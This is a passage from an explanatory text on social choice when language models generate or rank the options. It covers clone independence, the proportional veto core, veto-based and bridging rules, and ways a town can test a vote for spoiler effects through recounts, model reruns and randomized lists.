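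Some of these changes are less serious than a new winner. Delemazure's definition treats all tied options as winners, so a deletion that breaks a tie between two statements presumably counts as a change. Ties are common among five people, particularly under plurality, where two statements can easily get two first choices each.

How well a voting rule does depends heavily on the contest. In the skating data, the judges mostly agreed and there was usually a clear winner, so even plurality did well. The Scottish elections had no exact clones, although parties often ran several candidates. Delemazure used only complete rankings and counted each election as if it had one winner, though the real elections filled several seats.

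Near-clones caused more trouble than exact clones, as the proofs suggest. When one of the five participants separated a pair of statements, the full condition held 85% of the time under instant-runoff and 83% under ranked pairs, compared with 73% under plurality and 71% under Borda. The failures include cases where the deleted statement was the winner and its near-clone did not replace it, so the failure rates overstate how often a losing statement changed the outcome. The weaker condition held in at least 92% of cases under every rule. Across all pairs of statements, the full condition held 62% of the time under both instant-runoff and ranked pairs. The protection seems to weaken gradually as two statements get further apart on the ballots, although no guarantee covers the cases in between.

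The recounts suggest that Tessler and colleagues benefited from choosing a rule like Schulze over plurality. Because recounts reuse the original rankings, they can't show whether a losing statement changed how participants ranked the others. They also don't cover the simulated elections.

### Ties in small groups

When five people rank every option, each head-to-head result must be 3 to 2, 4 to 1 or 5 to 0. Four statements make six pairs, so at least two pairs must have the same margin. A simulated election with sixteen candidates has 120 pairs but only those three possible margins.

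Equal margins do no harm when there is a Condorcet winner, but otherwise they can leave the rule without a single winner. Arora, Eppstein and Huynh note in *Fast Schulze Voting Using Quickselect* that Schulze produces a single winner when all the margins differ, and needs a further procedure for ties. When a group of five ranks four statements, the margins can never all differ.

For example, suppose two people rank A, B, C, two rank B, C, A, and one ranks C, A, B. B beats C by 4 to 1, A beats B by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 3 to 2. Ranked pairs accepts B's win over C first, and the result then depends on which of the two 3-to-2 wins it takes next. If it takes A's win over B, A wins. If it takes C's win over A, B wins. Schulze ties A with B, so the tie-break decides the winner under either rule.

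A careless way of breaking ties can even undo clone independence. Tideman's original version of ranked pairs tried every order of the tied results and declared a tie between all the candidates that came top in at least one. Zavist and Tideman found an election with nine voters and seven candidates where this version fails clone independence. Ten head-to-head results have the same margin, and one candidate, *a*, comes top under some of the orders. When they delete a clone of a different candidate, *a* no longer comes top under any order, so *a*'s chance of winning depended on that clone.

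Zavist and Tideman break all the ties with one voter's ballot, drawn at random. The rule first considers the tied pairs that include that voter's favorite, then those that include the second choice, and so on. If a head-to-head vote is tied, the option higher on that ballot wins it. Since every voter ranks clones together, the chosen ballot does too, and no other option can end up between them in the final order. They prove that, with this addition, ranked pairs is independent of clones in every case. *The Schulze Method of Voting* (Schulze, 2018) devotes a chapter to tie-breaking, and its procedure also draws ballots at random.

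A town could break ties by drawing a ballot in public, which residents can check as easily as a rule that favors whichever proposal arrived first. Under the arrival rule, two copies of a proposal may come in days apart, with other proposals in between. The order of arrival then separates the clones, and Zavist and Tideman's proof no longer applies. The arrival rule also rewards anyone who uses a model to submit proposals within minutes of the opening.

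Near-clones also matter most in small groups. In a group of five, one person changing sides turns a 3 to 2 result into 2 to 3. A single participant who ranks something between two similar statements may therefore remove the protection of a clone-independent rule. In a town of thousands, one such ranking would almost never do so.

Asking everyone in a group of five another question takes very little time, so when two statements tie, the participants can vote between them. If all five vote, the result can't be another tie. In the example, they would choose A by 3 to 2.

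## Protecting minorities when a model can write any number of options

A clone-independent rule such as Schulze stops extra copies of an option from deciding a vote. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, argue that this can be a mistake when a model writes the options. They imagine a model that nearly always writes a neutral summary of a group's opinions but occasionally insults a minority. Suppose it writes one insult and 99 neutral statements that everyone sees as interchangeable. Of 100 voters, 51 slightly prefer the insult, and the other 49 rank it last.

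The neutral statements are clones, so Schulze treats them much like a single option, and the insult wins by 51 to 49. Ranked pairs and instant-runoff would also choose the insult. The majority barely cares and the minority objects strongly, but the ballots don't record that difference.

When a model writes 99 neutral statements and one insult in 100 attempts, Chooi and colleagues think the neutral statements should affect the result. The insult is a fringe option, and they want a rule that lets a minority keep it from winning.

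### The proportional veto core

They build on an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. It gives every group of voters the power to block a share of the options that matches the group's share of the electorate. With *n* voters, a group *T* blocks an option if all its members prefer every option in some set *S* to it, and

share of the options in *S* > 1 − |*T*|/*n*

The proportional veto core consists of the options that no group of voters can block. To block the insult in the example, the 49 voters must all prefer more than 51% of the options to it. They prefer 99%, so they can. Any two of them could also block it, since two voters need more than 98%. The 51 voters who like the insult can't block the neutral statements, because they would need to agree on more than 49% of the options, and the insult is only 1%.

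The core can also exclude a majority's first choice in a group the size of those in the Habermas Machine experiments, where five people ranked four statements. Two people can block a statement if they both prefer more than 60% of the statements to it. With four statements, that means all three others, so any two people who share a last choice can block it. If three people rank a statement first and the other two rank it last, the core excludes it even though it wins under the Schulze method.

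A model can write an unlimited number of statements, so Chooi and colleagues measure a set of statements by the chance that the model writes one of them, given by the model's output distribution. With unlimited statements, the core can be empty. Suppose the model writes statement 1 half the time, statement 2 a quarter of the time, and so on, and every voter prefers statements with higher numbers. The voters can then block any statement as a group, because they all prefer the next one.

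The researchers therefore add a tolerance, ε, to the right-hand side of the condition, which makes blocking harder. They score a statement by its critical ε, the smallest tolerance at which no group can block it. The insult's critical ε is 0.48, because the 49 voters prefer 99% of the statements to it and needed to prefer only 51% to block it. Lower scores are better, and a score of 0 means that no group can block the statement even without a tolerance.

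### Striking out statements

The procedure for finding an acceptable statement is simple:

1. The model writes a number of statements.
2. Software picks a voter at random, who strikes out the remaining statement they like least.
3. Step 2 repeats until one statement is left. The software may pick the same voter more than once.

The 100 statements above allow 99 strikes. The first of the 49 voters to get a turn strikes out the insult. Each turn has a 49% chance of going to one of them, so the insult will almost certainly be gone within the first ten turns.

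To see why the survivor is hard to block, suppose one group makes 49 of the 99 strikes. Each strike removes a statement that the person striking it likes less than the survivor, so none of those 49 statements is preferred to the survivor by everyone in the group. Leaving out the survivor too, everyone in the group can prefer at most 50 of the 100 statements to it. The group would need more than 50.5 (100 × (1 − 49/99)) to block the survivor, so it can't. The same argument works for a group of any size.

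This shows that the survivor is in the core for the sampled statements and voters. Whether it would also be acceptable to the whole population, given everything the model might have written, depends on the sample size.

### How many statements are enough

At any tolerance ε, the acceptable statements make up at least a share ε of the model's output. Chooi and colleagues prove this by imagining that each voter vetoes an equal part of the distribution until only a share ε remains, then showing that nobody can block what is left.

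Each new statement therefore has a probability of at least ε of being acceptable, and the chance that *m* statements all fail is at most (1 − ε)^*m*. So ln(1/δ)/ε statements are enough to include an acceptable one with probability at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives 30 statements.

For the Habermas Machine's 16 candidate statements and the same 95% probability, the formula guarantees an acceptable statement only at a tolerance of about 0.19. At that tolerance, a group of 49% could block a statement only if it preferred more than 70% of the model's possible statements to that one. This guarantee covers the worst case, so the best of 16 statements will often be much better.

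Even if the list contains an acceptable statement, someone still has to identify it. Suppose the model only ever writes two statements, the voters divide evenly between them, and the tolerance is 0.1. If the model writes the first statement 61% of the time, its supporters can block the second, because 61% is more than the 60% they need. If it writes the second 61% of the time, the second statement's supporters can block the first. A short list will probably contain both statements, but someone has to work out which one the model writes more often. Getting this right 95% of the time takes just over 50 draws. If the split is 52 to 48, which is enough to decide the matter at a tolerance of 0.01, it takes about 1,700.

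The error in a sample's estimate of a share shrinks with the square root of the sample's size, so cutting the tolerance ε to a tenth takes roughly a hundred times as many draws. Chooi and colleagues prove that no procedure can avoid this 1/ε² growth in the worst case, and that theirs comes close to the limit. The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of voters, which helps in a large city.

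The full guarantee still demands a lot of work from voters. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 10,800 statements, and the first voter would have to pick the worst of them all. Voters could instead compare two statements at a time, but the simplest method, comparing every pair, takes 4,950 comparisons even with 100 statements. A town that wanted the formal guarantee would have to let a model predict which statements voters would strike and accept some errors.

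### Experiments with simulated voters

Much smaller samples worked well in the researchers' experiments. They chose six US policy topics, from abortion to the environment, and gave a model, GPT-5 mini, descriptions of 100 fictional adults per trial. For each person, the model wrote one statement and ranked all 100. Each voting rule then saw only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements. The researchers scored its choice against the full set:

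| Rule | Average critical ε, abortion | Range of averages, other five topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto rule | 0.0008 | 0.0000–0.0014 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0005–0.0025 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0030–0.0040 |
| Instant-runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0050–0.0233 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0128–0.0460 |
| Random choice | 0.0609 | 0.0072–0.0108 |

The veto rule here always picks from the core of the ballots it counts, so it should do well on a score based on the core. More surprisingly, plurality did worse than a random choice on every topic. The standard rules came out in the same order on real ballots from PrefLib, including those from the Habermas Machine experiments.

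Schulze's averages are low too. On abortion, 75% of its choices scored below 0.01, compared with 95% for the veto rule, though its worst 1% scored about 0.14 or higher. An outcome like the insult example is possible under Schulze, but these results suggest that it is rare. However, the test was mild, because the model wrote every statement under a prompt to look for common ground.

Simulated rankings can also be unreliable. When the researchers asked models to rank all 100 statements at once, even the most capable models often produced nearly the same ranking for very different people. Scoring each statement worked little better. In one setup, the resulting ranking almost exactly reversed the order in which the model had received the statements. The researchers eventually had the model pick each person's ten best and ten worst statements, then repeat this with the remaining ones.

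They also asked a GPT model to write a common-ground statement itself. These are its average scores on abortion, for the mixed population and for populations made up only of conservatives or only of progressives:

| What the model saw | Mixed | Conservative | Progressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The topic | 0.010 | 0.278 | 0.019 |
| The topic and 20 statements | 0.006 | 0.231 | 0.010 |
| The same, plus 20 voters' rankings | 0.003 | 0.198 | 0.006 |
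| The topic and descriptions of 20 voters | 0.003 | 0.107 | 0.006 |
| (Veto rule, for comparison) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.000 |

With the mixed population, the model did better than Schulze even when given only the topic. With conservatives, its statements were far worse, and only the version with a description of the voters beat a random choice (0.175). A score of 0.278 could mean, for example, that 60% of the voters prefer the same 68% of the statements. The gap was much smaller on most other topics, so the statements the model writes as common ground may suit conservatives particularly poorly on abortion.

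Giving a model more information didn't always help. When the GPT model had to choose one of the existing statements, its average score on abortion worsened from 0.004 to 0.014 (lower is better) after it saw the voters' rankings.

### Copies count again

The veto core protects the minority in the first example because the model wrote 99 neutral statements. If it had written one neutral statement and one insult, the insult would have stayed in the core and the neutral statement would not. The 51 voters who prefer the insult need to prefer only 49% of the options to the neutral statement to block it, and the insult would be 50% of the options. The veto core depends on the number of copies by design, which gives power to whoever controls that number.

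When there are only two kinds of statement, and voters see the wordings of each kind as interchangeable, a kind wins if its share of the voters plus its share of the statements is more than 100%. The neutral statements win because they have 49% of the voters and 99% of the statements, a total of 148%.

Suppose 80% of residents want a library and 20% want a car park, but a model writes the car park proposal 90% of the time. Adding each option's share of residents to its share of proposals gives 110% for the car park and 90% for the library, so the veto core contains only car park proposals. Schulze would elect the library, and the veto core would contain only library proposals if the model wrote the two equally often. The extra car park drafts change the outcome even though residents' preferences stay the same, much as extra copies do under the Borda count. The veto core can't distinguish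 a proposal that is rare because it is insulting from a good one that the model rarely writes.

A developer could cause this by accident when training the model, and an organizer could do it on purpose by rewording the prompt. Residents could do it too if the town treated everything they submitted as a sample of the distribution.

### Choosing the distribution

Chooi and colleagues agree that the distribution has to be acceptable to the voters, and they suggest several ways of choosing it.

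A town could use a language model's own output as a neutral starting point. It could use a model trained for this purpose or a base model, which has not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Base models seem to be more politically moderate. The results for conservatives are a reason for caution. They concern single statements by one assistant model, so a base model might do better, but a town would have to check this with its own residents.

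Alternatively, software could pick a resident at random and have the model write a statement from that person's perspective, as in the experiments. Each resident would have the same chance of selection, so a campaign could not gain weight by sending thousands of letters. Tessler and colleagues describe a similar ideal for the Habermas Machine, in which the candidate statements together reflect majority and minority opinions in proportion.

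It also weakens the protection when opinion is polarized. If the 51 voters' perspectives all produce insults and the other 49 all produce neutral statements, the insults have 51% of the voters and 51% of the statements. The majority gets its way because these shares add up to 102%, which is more than 100%.

A compromise can still win if the model writes it often enough. Suppose 45% of the statements insult the minority, 45% insult the majority, and 10% are a compromise that everyone ranks between the two. The 49 minority voters can block an insult against them because they prefer 55% of the statements to it, more than the 51% they need. The majority can likewise block the insults aimed at it. Neither side can block the compromise, because each prefers only 45% of the statements to it. The Schulze method would still elect an insult to the minority, since 51 voters put those first.

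The researchers' third suggestion is to weight each statement by its total value to voters, which makes highly valued statements harder to block. If more than half of the voters rank a statement first and it has more than half of the total value, it is the only one in the core (at a small enough tolerance). This method requires information about how strongly people feel, but rankings don't contain that information and people can exaggerate it.

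It might not get rid of the copy problem either. Suppose every resident divides 100 points between a library and a car park, 60 to 40. If someone adds a second car park proposal, and residents value it as much as the first, rescaling to a total of 100 gives the library 43 points and the two car parks together 57.

Giving every possible statement equal weight can leave out the ones that matter, even though it sounds neutral. Chooi and colleagues give an example in which the options are all the numbers from 0 to 1, 99 voters like only 0, and one voter likes only 1. Equal weighting gives 0 and 1 no weight, because there are infinitely many numbers between them.

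Drawing a random resident seems the easiest of these methods to justify to the public, since it gives each person equal weight. Whichever method it uses, the town should choose the model, the prompt and the number of draws before it sees any statements. Otherwise, an organizer could keep changing the prompt until the core contained the result they wanted.

### Weighting options by votes

A town could instead let votes determine each option's weight. In *k-ApprovalVeto* (2025), Kizilkaya and Kempe study a family of rules in which every voter first gives one point to each of their *k* favorite options. Each voter then casts *k* vetoes, each of which takes a point from their lowest-ranked remaining option. An option is eliminated if it has no points left when a veto reaches it.

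With *k* = 1, copies of the neutral statement gain nothing, because each voter has only one point to give. But the insult wins, since it starts with 51 points and the 49 voters who oppose it can remove only 49.

With *k* = 2, the 51 voters must also give a point to a neutral statement. The insult still has 51 points, but its opponents now have 98 vetoes, so a neutral statement wins. Adding more neutral copies wouldn't change the result, but adding a second insult would, because each majority voter could then give both points to insults. The two insults would have 102 points in total against 98 vetoes, so an insult would win again. The rule limits how much each side can gain from copies, but doesn't eliminate the gain.

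Higher values of *k* protect smaller groups but can allow worse outcomes for the electorate as a whole. When *k* equals the number of options, the possible winners are exactly the proportional veto core. Kizilkaya and Kempe treat voters and options as points on a map, where people prefer closer options. With *k* = 1, the total distance from the voters to the winner is at most three times the lowest possible total, which is the best guarantee that a rule without randomness can give from rankings alone. With *k* = 2, the limit is five times, and for a town with 12 options it rises to 23 times at the highest values of *k*.

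Counting only first choices can also leave a compromise tied with one that every voter likes less, a problem that *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) examines. Suppose a model writes two extreme statements, X and Y, and two compromises, A and B, for two voters. One voter ranks them X, A, B, Y, and the other ranks them Y, A, B, X. Neither compromise is anyone's first choice, so both get no weight, and all four statements tie even though both voters prefer A to B.

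Rossi solves this by also giving every option a small, equal weight. In this example, A then wins outright. Rossi proves that if the extra weight is small enough for the number of voters, the winner's total distance is still at most three times the lowest total distance. Copies regain a little influence because each one now adds some weight of its own.

### When the veto core chooses badly

The veto core can also pick an option that nobody likes. Suppose ten residents rank 11 proposals. Each of the first ten proposals is a different resident's last choice, and everyone ranks the eleventh second to last. A single resident can block a proposal if they prefer more than 90% of the proposals to it. Each resident prefers ten of the 11, or 91%, to their last choice, so they block it, and only the eleventh proposal remains. If everyone approves all but their bottom two, the eleventh proposal wins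 with no approvals, although each of the others has nine.

Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) describe a similar failure in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* One of their corrections prevents people from helping to block an option they approve, which wouldn't help here because each resident disapproves of the proposal they block. Their preferred version makes a minority's power to block an option depend on how many voters approve it, and requires approval from at least half of all voters. This would rule out the eleventh proposal. However, their method decides which options are acceptable and may return several or none, so the town would need another step to choose one.

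The ordinary core often has several members too. On average, it contains about half the options when voters' rankings are random and voters far outnumber options (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020, *Computing the proportional veto core*). Chooi and colleagues suggest choosing the member with the highest Borda score. This would favor options with broad support, but a losing copy could then change which core member wins.

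### Methods that don't use vetoes

Bridging scores, which favor statements with support across opposing groups, can also pick a single statement. In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) criticize platforms for relying on one division of the participants, because a single division can miss a minority that doesn't match any of its groups. Pol.is, for example, sorts participants into groups and scores each statement by multiplying the groups' approval rates. Blair and colleagues instead use each comment to divide participants into those who approve it and those who don't, then average a statement's score over these divisions.

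Averaging a statement's scores across divisions covers more disagreements, but it makes the result depend on which comments are on the list. Suppose statement X scores 0.5 on a division over dogs and 0.1 on one over taxes, while statement Y scores 0.2 and 0.3. X leads by 0.30 to 0.25. If someone adds two copies of the comment about taxes, that division counts three times, and Y leads by 0.275 to 0.20. The comment about taxes can change the leader without winning or even being popular.

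A system could also avoid a list of candidates. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) describes a method in which a model writes a single statement a few words at a time. A model estimates how likely each participant would be to write the text so far. The system explores several continuations and keeps those that score best for the least satisfied participant.

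They tested this on three questions from the Habermas Machine data. They measured how unlikely the finished statement was under the model standing in for the least satisfied participant, so lower scores are better. Their best search method scored 2.9, compared with 6.4 for the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.7 for the Habermas Machine's original statements. The comparison favors the new method because the search directly optimized this measure and the original statements came from a different model. The likelihoods also correlated only fairly weakly with people's ratings.

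Because there is no list of competing statements, nobody can add a copy of one. But the base model still proposes the words that the search considers, so it can exclude a compromise before any participant's preferences count. Blair and Larson offer no fairness guarantee for a single statement, and they recommend using the results to inform a group's discussion until researchers understand the method better.

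## Testing a process for spoilers

A town can look for spoilers by recounting the ballots without a losing option, rerunning the model without that option, or giving different people different lists.

| Test | What the town changes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Recount | The ballots, after the vote | Any effect the option had on what residents wanted or on which options reached the ballot |
| Model rerun | The list in the prompt | How people would vote |
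| Different lists | What randomly chosen people see | Small effects, unless thousands take part |

All three tests need records, which the town has to start keeping before the first proposal arrives:

- every submission in its original wording, including those the town later merges or drops
- every merge, with the reason for it
- every prompt and the model's full output, with the model's version, the order of the options and any scores
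- the list each resident saw, and its order
- every ballot as the resident filled it in, without a name

The town should keep the original submissions, because nobody can undo a merge without them. It should also keep model runs it decided not to use. Otherwise, an organizer could run the model ten times and save only the result they liked. In a group of five, a ranking may reveal who wrote it even without a name, so the town shouldn't automatically publish ballots from groups that small.

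### The recount test

To run a recount, software deletes one losing option from every ballot, moves up the options ranked below it, and counts again. It then restores that option and deletes the next losing one. With 12 proposals and one winner, this takes 11 recounts.

*The Spoiler Effect in Multiwinner Ranked-Choice Elections* tests 999 Scottish council elections, with 4,006 losing candidates in total, for spoilers. Scotland uses a version of the single transferable vote (STV), which extends instant-runoff voting to elections with several seats. The paper finds at least one spoiler in 49 of the elections under Scotland's rule and in 24 under Meek STV, a more refined version.

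How a process counts incomplete rankings can affect how often spoilers occur. The researchers tried two ways of counting Borda ballots that left candidates out. One gave each missing candidate the points for the next open place, and the other gave them no points. The first method produced spoilers in 165 elections and the second in 44. The town should therefore choose its counting method before the vote, or ask residents to rank every option.

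If some ballots run out of options during a recount, the town can check whether they could change the result by counting them all for one side and then all for the other. Six such ballots can't overturn a lead of ten votes. *Simpler Than You Think* (2026) finds that filling in missing choices has a real chance of changing the winner only in very close elections.

Deleting one option at a time can miss a spoiler effect caused by a group of copies. Suppose 54 residents want a park but divide evenly among three versions, and 46 want housing. Under plurality voting, housing wins by 46 to 18, 18 and 18. Deleting one version passes its 18 votes to the other two, but neither can then have more than 36, so housing still wins. The park wins 54 to 46 only if two versions are deleted. The clone condition, as Delemazure states it, covers this case because it involves removing all but one of a set of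 clones.

It makes more sense for the town to delete groups of options it identified as similar before the vote than to have software try deleting all 2,047 combinations of the 11 losers. Unless the winner beats or ties every other option head to head, some deletion will always unseat it, because one of them leaves only the winner and an option that beats it.

Very weak options can change the result when a recount fills several places, as on a shortlist. In one Edinburgh ward in 2022, ten candidates ran for four seats and all six losers were spoilers, including one with only 17 first choices. Deleting any one of five losers gave the last seat to the sixth loser, and deleting the sixth gave it to one of the other five.

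Software can also add an imaginary copy of an option to the ballots, directly below the original, and recount them. This shows how the counting rule would handle a copy before anyone submits one. In the Scottish data, adding a copy was most likely to make a winner lose their seat under the version of Borda that gives no points to candidates left off a ballot, and under a rule where each voter supports only one candidate.

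A recount can't undo an option's effect on what residents want, as the expensive housing scheme showed. Comparing counting rules on the same ballots is limited in a similar way, because people may vote differently under a different rule. The researchers expect the Scottish ballots to be a better guide to other proportional systems than to majoritarian ones, where voters and parties have different incentives.

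### Rerunning the model

Suppose a model ranks the town's 12 proposals in one prompt. The town could draw 20 random orders and, for each order, make these calls:

1. Two identical calls with all 12 proposals.
2. Eleven calls that each leave out a different losing proposal and keep the others in order.
3. One call that adds a paraphrase of a losing proposal.

This makes 280 calls. The differences between identical calls show how much the model varies by chance, and the differences between orders show how much order matters on top of that. The town can then see whether deleting or adding a proposal changes the result more than repeating the same call does. (If it compares scores and not just winners, it should subtract the noise, as the Jev study did.)

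Suppose the park comes first in 19 of the 20 runs with the full list, but in only 12 of the 20 without the library. If the library made no difference, a gap this large would arise about 2% of the time. But the town is testing 11 deletions, and if the tests were independent, there would be a 43% chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level. The town should repeat any suspicious comparison with new calls before concluding that the deleted option, such as the library, is a spoiler.

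The Jev study offers some practical precautions. Rajput and colleagues made all their calls in random order so that a change in the service partway through would not affect just one type of list. They also requested a fixed version of the model and set the program to stop if another version answered. The run paused for about six hours when their account ran out of credit, but they repeated the original calls at the end and found no sign that the model had changed.

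The paraphrase also needs checking, because it can be a stronger option than the text it copies. In a quarter of the close cases, Jev gave the paraphrase a higher score than the original wording. The test would be more reliable if it used several paraphrases and a person checked that none added a new claim.

If the model also merges proposals or writes summaries, the town should rerun those steps and pass each new output to the next step. In some cases, deleting a proposal changes the final scores only if the model merges the remaining proposals again instead of reusing the old merged list.

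Even a large change in the model's output may not affect the vote, because residents might ignore a score or notice that a summary is wrong. A decoy can also influence the people who read the model's answers even when those answers are stable.

### Giving people different lists

To learn how an option affects people's preferences among the others, the town can randomly give each resident a list with or without it. Residents rank the options they see, and the town compares the share in each group who prefer the park to housing. The town should run this as a trial before the real vote, because it couldn't fairly combine binding ballots from residents who had different choices.

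The number of people needed for each list is roughly

n = 2 × p(1 − p) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where *p* is the average support across the two lists and *d* is the difference the town wants to detect. The 1.96 sets the test at the 5% level, which means a 5% chance of a false alarm if the list has no effect. The 0.84 gives 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size *d*. When support is near 50%, p(1 − p) is about 0.25 and the formula becomes 3.92/d².

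Detecting a shift from 50% to 55% therefore takes about 1,570 people per list, and a 10-point shift takes about 390. The expensive housing scheme changed the choices of six of the town's 100 residents, a shift that would take almost 1,100 people per list to detect. The town could put only 50 on each list, so the smallest shift it could reliably detect is 28 points.

If people discuss the options in groups before voting, the test needs more people, because group members influence one another. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.1 between members' answers, the number needed for each list rises from 1,570 to about 2,200 people, or 440 groups. A single assembly couldn't run this test, but a company that runs hundreds of such groups could, and could share the results.

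Small assemblies therefore have to rely more on recounts, which use every ballot and have no sampling error if everyone votes. To estimate effects on preferences, they need larger studies from elsewhere, such as the decoy experiments, though a town's residents may differ from people choosing laptops. The Habermas Machine ballots help show how often losing statements change the count in groups of five.

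A small group can also test the same people before and after an option is added. The town could ask all 100 residents to choose between the park and housing, then show them the expensive scheme and have them rank all three. Suppose six residents switch to housing and none switches to the park. If switches in either direction were equally likely, all six would go the same way about 3% of the time. But people tend to repeat their first answer, which hides part of the effect, and some may switch because they had longer to think.

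A town could run a similar test by voting before and after people see a model's ranking. In *When AI Influence Helps or Hurts*, Karge, Ferguson and colleagues assume that each person copies the AI's first choice with some fixed probability and otherwise keeps their own. Suppose the best option leads a rival by 30 points in the first vote, and the AI then backs the rival. If 20% of people copy the AI, the best option keeps 80% of its lead, or 24 points, while the rival gains 20, so the best option should still win. If 30% copy it, the lead shrinks to 21 points and the rival gains 30, so the rival should win. The town could estimate the copying rate from the two votes, though the paper's model assumes that one option is truly best and that everyone is equally likely to copy.

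An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If a new proposal makes ten residents switch to housing and ten others switch to the park, support for each stays the same.

### When a third option carries information

A test can show that a losing option changed the result, but not that the change was a mistake. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that we can't tell whether someone is being consistent from their choices alone, without also knowing their objectives, values or norms.

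The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences gives two examples of people who fail the deletion test without being confused. A polite dinner guest leaves the last apple in the basket but takes it if there is also an orange, because then the guest is not taking the last piece of fruit. Someone visiting a friend would stay for tea but goes home when the friend offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the visitor has learned something about the friend from the offer.

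Similarly, residents would learn from a proposal for a flood wall that the site floods, and some might then prefer the park to housing. Including the proposal could therefore improve the decision even if it lost badly. Sen's *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997) adds that preferences can depend on how a choice is made and who makes it, so residents might accept a park they had voted for but object to it if a model had picked it.

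People's rankings of third options can also show how strongly they prefer one of the first two to the other. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2026) uses an example from the economist David Pearce. Four of five kindergarten children prefer plan X to plan Y because X gives each of them 1,001 toys instead of 1,000, but the fifth child will die under X and be cured under Y. A majority vote picks X. Asking the children how each plan compares with other possible outcomes would reveal that four of them have almost nothing at stake.

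Delemazure, Lang and Pierczyński (2024), in *Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives under the Lens of Pairwise Distortion*, tested how much such information helps. In their opening example, 51% of voters rank X first, Y second and 100 other options below. The other 49% rank Y first and X last. X wins a majority vote against Y, but the second group probably feels more strongly about the choice between them, and the Borda count picks Y.

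They simulated groups of 30 voters choosing among up to 15 options and calculated how much total satisfaction the group lost when a rule picked the worse of two options. They used both random preferences and real ratings of bars. As they added options, Borda and a rule that counts how many rivals each option beats generally got better at picking between two options, while plurality got worse. The average gains were small because a majority vote between the two was already close to the best choice.

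The benefit also depends on which options are added. The researchers placed voters and options on a line, with voters preferring closer options, and calculated the worst result any set of voters could produce. A simple majority vote between two options can pick one whose total distance from the voters is three times the other's. With 12 options spread evenly along the line, Borda reduces this limit to about 1.2 times, but the limit rises to 23 times when almost all 12 are at nearly the same point, as happens when a model writes many versions of one proposal.

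Maskin's argument has the same limit. If someone ranks Z between X and Y, we should expect a larger gap between their feelings about X and Y than if they ranked Z above or below both. The proof assumes that, before seeing the rankings, an observer has no reason to treat the three options differently. This assumption fails if the observer knows that Z is a copy of Y. Everyone who prefers Y to X will then rank Z close to Y, so Z's position doesn't indicate how much they prefer Y to X.

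Peitler and Schlag propose a rule that handles copies better. It scales each person's satisfaction from 0 for the worst option on the list to 1 for the best, then adds up the scores. Deleting an option can change the result only if at least one person liked it more than all the remaining options or less than all of them. Deleting a copy that people value the same as the original therefore never changes the result. However, the rule requires information about how strongly people feel, and someone could still influence the result by submitting a proposal that one side hates.

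### Information, duplication, display or model error

These arguments suggest asking why the losing option changed the result before treating the change as a fault:

| Possible cause | How to check |
|---|---|
| New information | Give people the fact without the option. The change should remain. |
| Duplication | Add more copies. The change should grow, though no one has learned anything new. |
| Display | Keep the list and change the order or layout. The change should disappear. |
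| Model error | Compare the model's output with the original proposals. They should contain no reason for the change. |

Ballots give a further clue about duplication if one checks whether residents who ranked the spoiler first preferred the actual winner or the option that would have won without the spoiler. In the Scottish recounts under the rule where each voter supports one candidate, 97% of cases showed these voters preferring the option that lost out, which fits vote splitting. Under the version of Borda that gives missing candidates points, they preferred the actual winner in 94% of cases, so the spoiler had usually helped the option its supporters liked better.

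A proposal that copies another but adds one important fact is harder to classify. Suppose 58 residents prefer housing and 42 prefer park A. Someone then uses a model to submit park B, which has the same design but cites an engineer's report that the site floods. Four residents read this and switch from housing to the park. Everyone ranks park B just below park A, and the town uses the Borda count:

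| Residents | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | Housing | Park A | Park B |
| 46 | Park A | Park B | Housing |

Park A wins with 146 points to housing's 108. Deleting park B leaves housing ahead by 54 to 46, so the extra copy of the park changed the winner. The report also changed four residents' minds, which the town has no reason to undo, but that wasn't enough to change the winner.

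A second copy with the same report would increase park A's lead from 38 points to 84, even if no one else changed their mind. If the report had persuaded ten residents instead of four, park A would have won 52 to 48 with park B deleted, and the town could accept that result as informed by the report.

The town can separate the two effects by giving everyone the report and then holding a vote between park A and housing. This works less well if park B also adds a pond to hold the floodwater, because it is then a different park, and some residents may rank it between park A and housing because they care about flooding. Their rankings contain real information, but the Borda count will still reward the extra park. The effects are also harder to separate if seeing an argument twice makes people more convinced, because the copy then changes their preferences without adding any information.

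Even the expensive housing scheme could be informative if it is a genuine offer from another builder, because residents would learn from it that the original scheme is cheap for what it provides. They wouldn't learn this if a supporter of the original had invented the expensive scheme to look bad. The ballots could be identical in both cases, so someone would have to check the offer or show residents typical building costs instead of the expensive scheme.

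### What to do after finding a spoiler

The least disruptive response is to publish the result with and without the option and let the original decision stand. This suits a harmless change or a decision that would be hard to reopen. The losing side may treat any change as proof of cheating, especially if the town doesn't explain the cause. The town should also report the tests that found nothing, so residents can see how many it ran.

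It could also hold a head-to-head vote between the winner and the option that would have won without the spoiler. Housing won the town's first vote, but park A would beat it 55 to 45 head-to-head. If the group's preferences form a cycle, though, a second vote may replace one dispute with another. In the shortlist example, A wins and B is a spoiler for C. C would beat A in a second vote, but B's supporters could then point out that B beats C.

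Under the narrower definition that Holliday and Pacuit prefer, a spoiler must lose head-to-head to the option it harms. Park B loses to park A, so there is a good case for giving park A a second vote, but not for giving one to park C, which loses to park B.

A second vote has other risks. Turnout may differ, and a decoy may still influence people who remember it. If every spoiler triggers another vote, supporters of a losing option have a reason to submit copies until they get a new vote.

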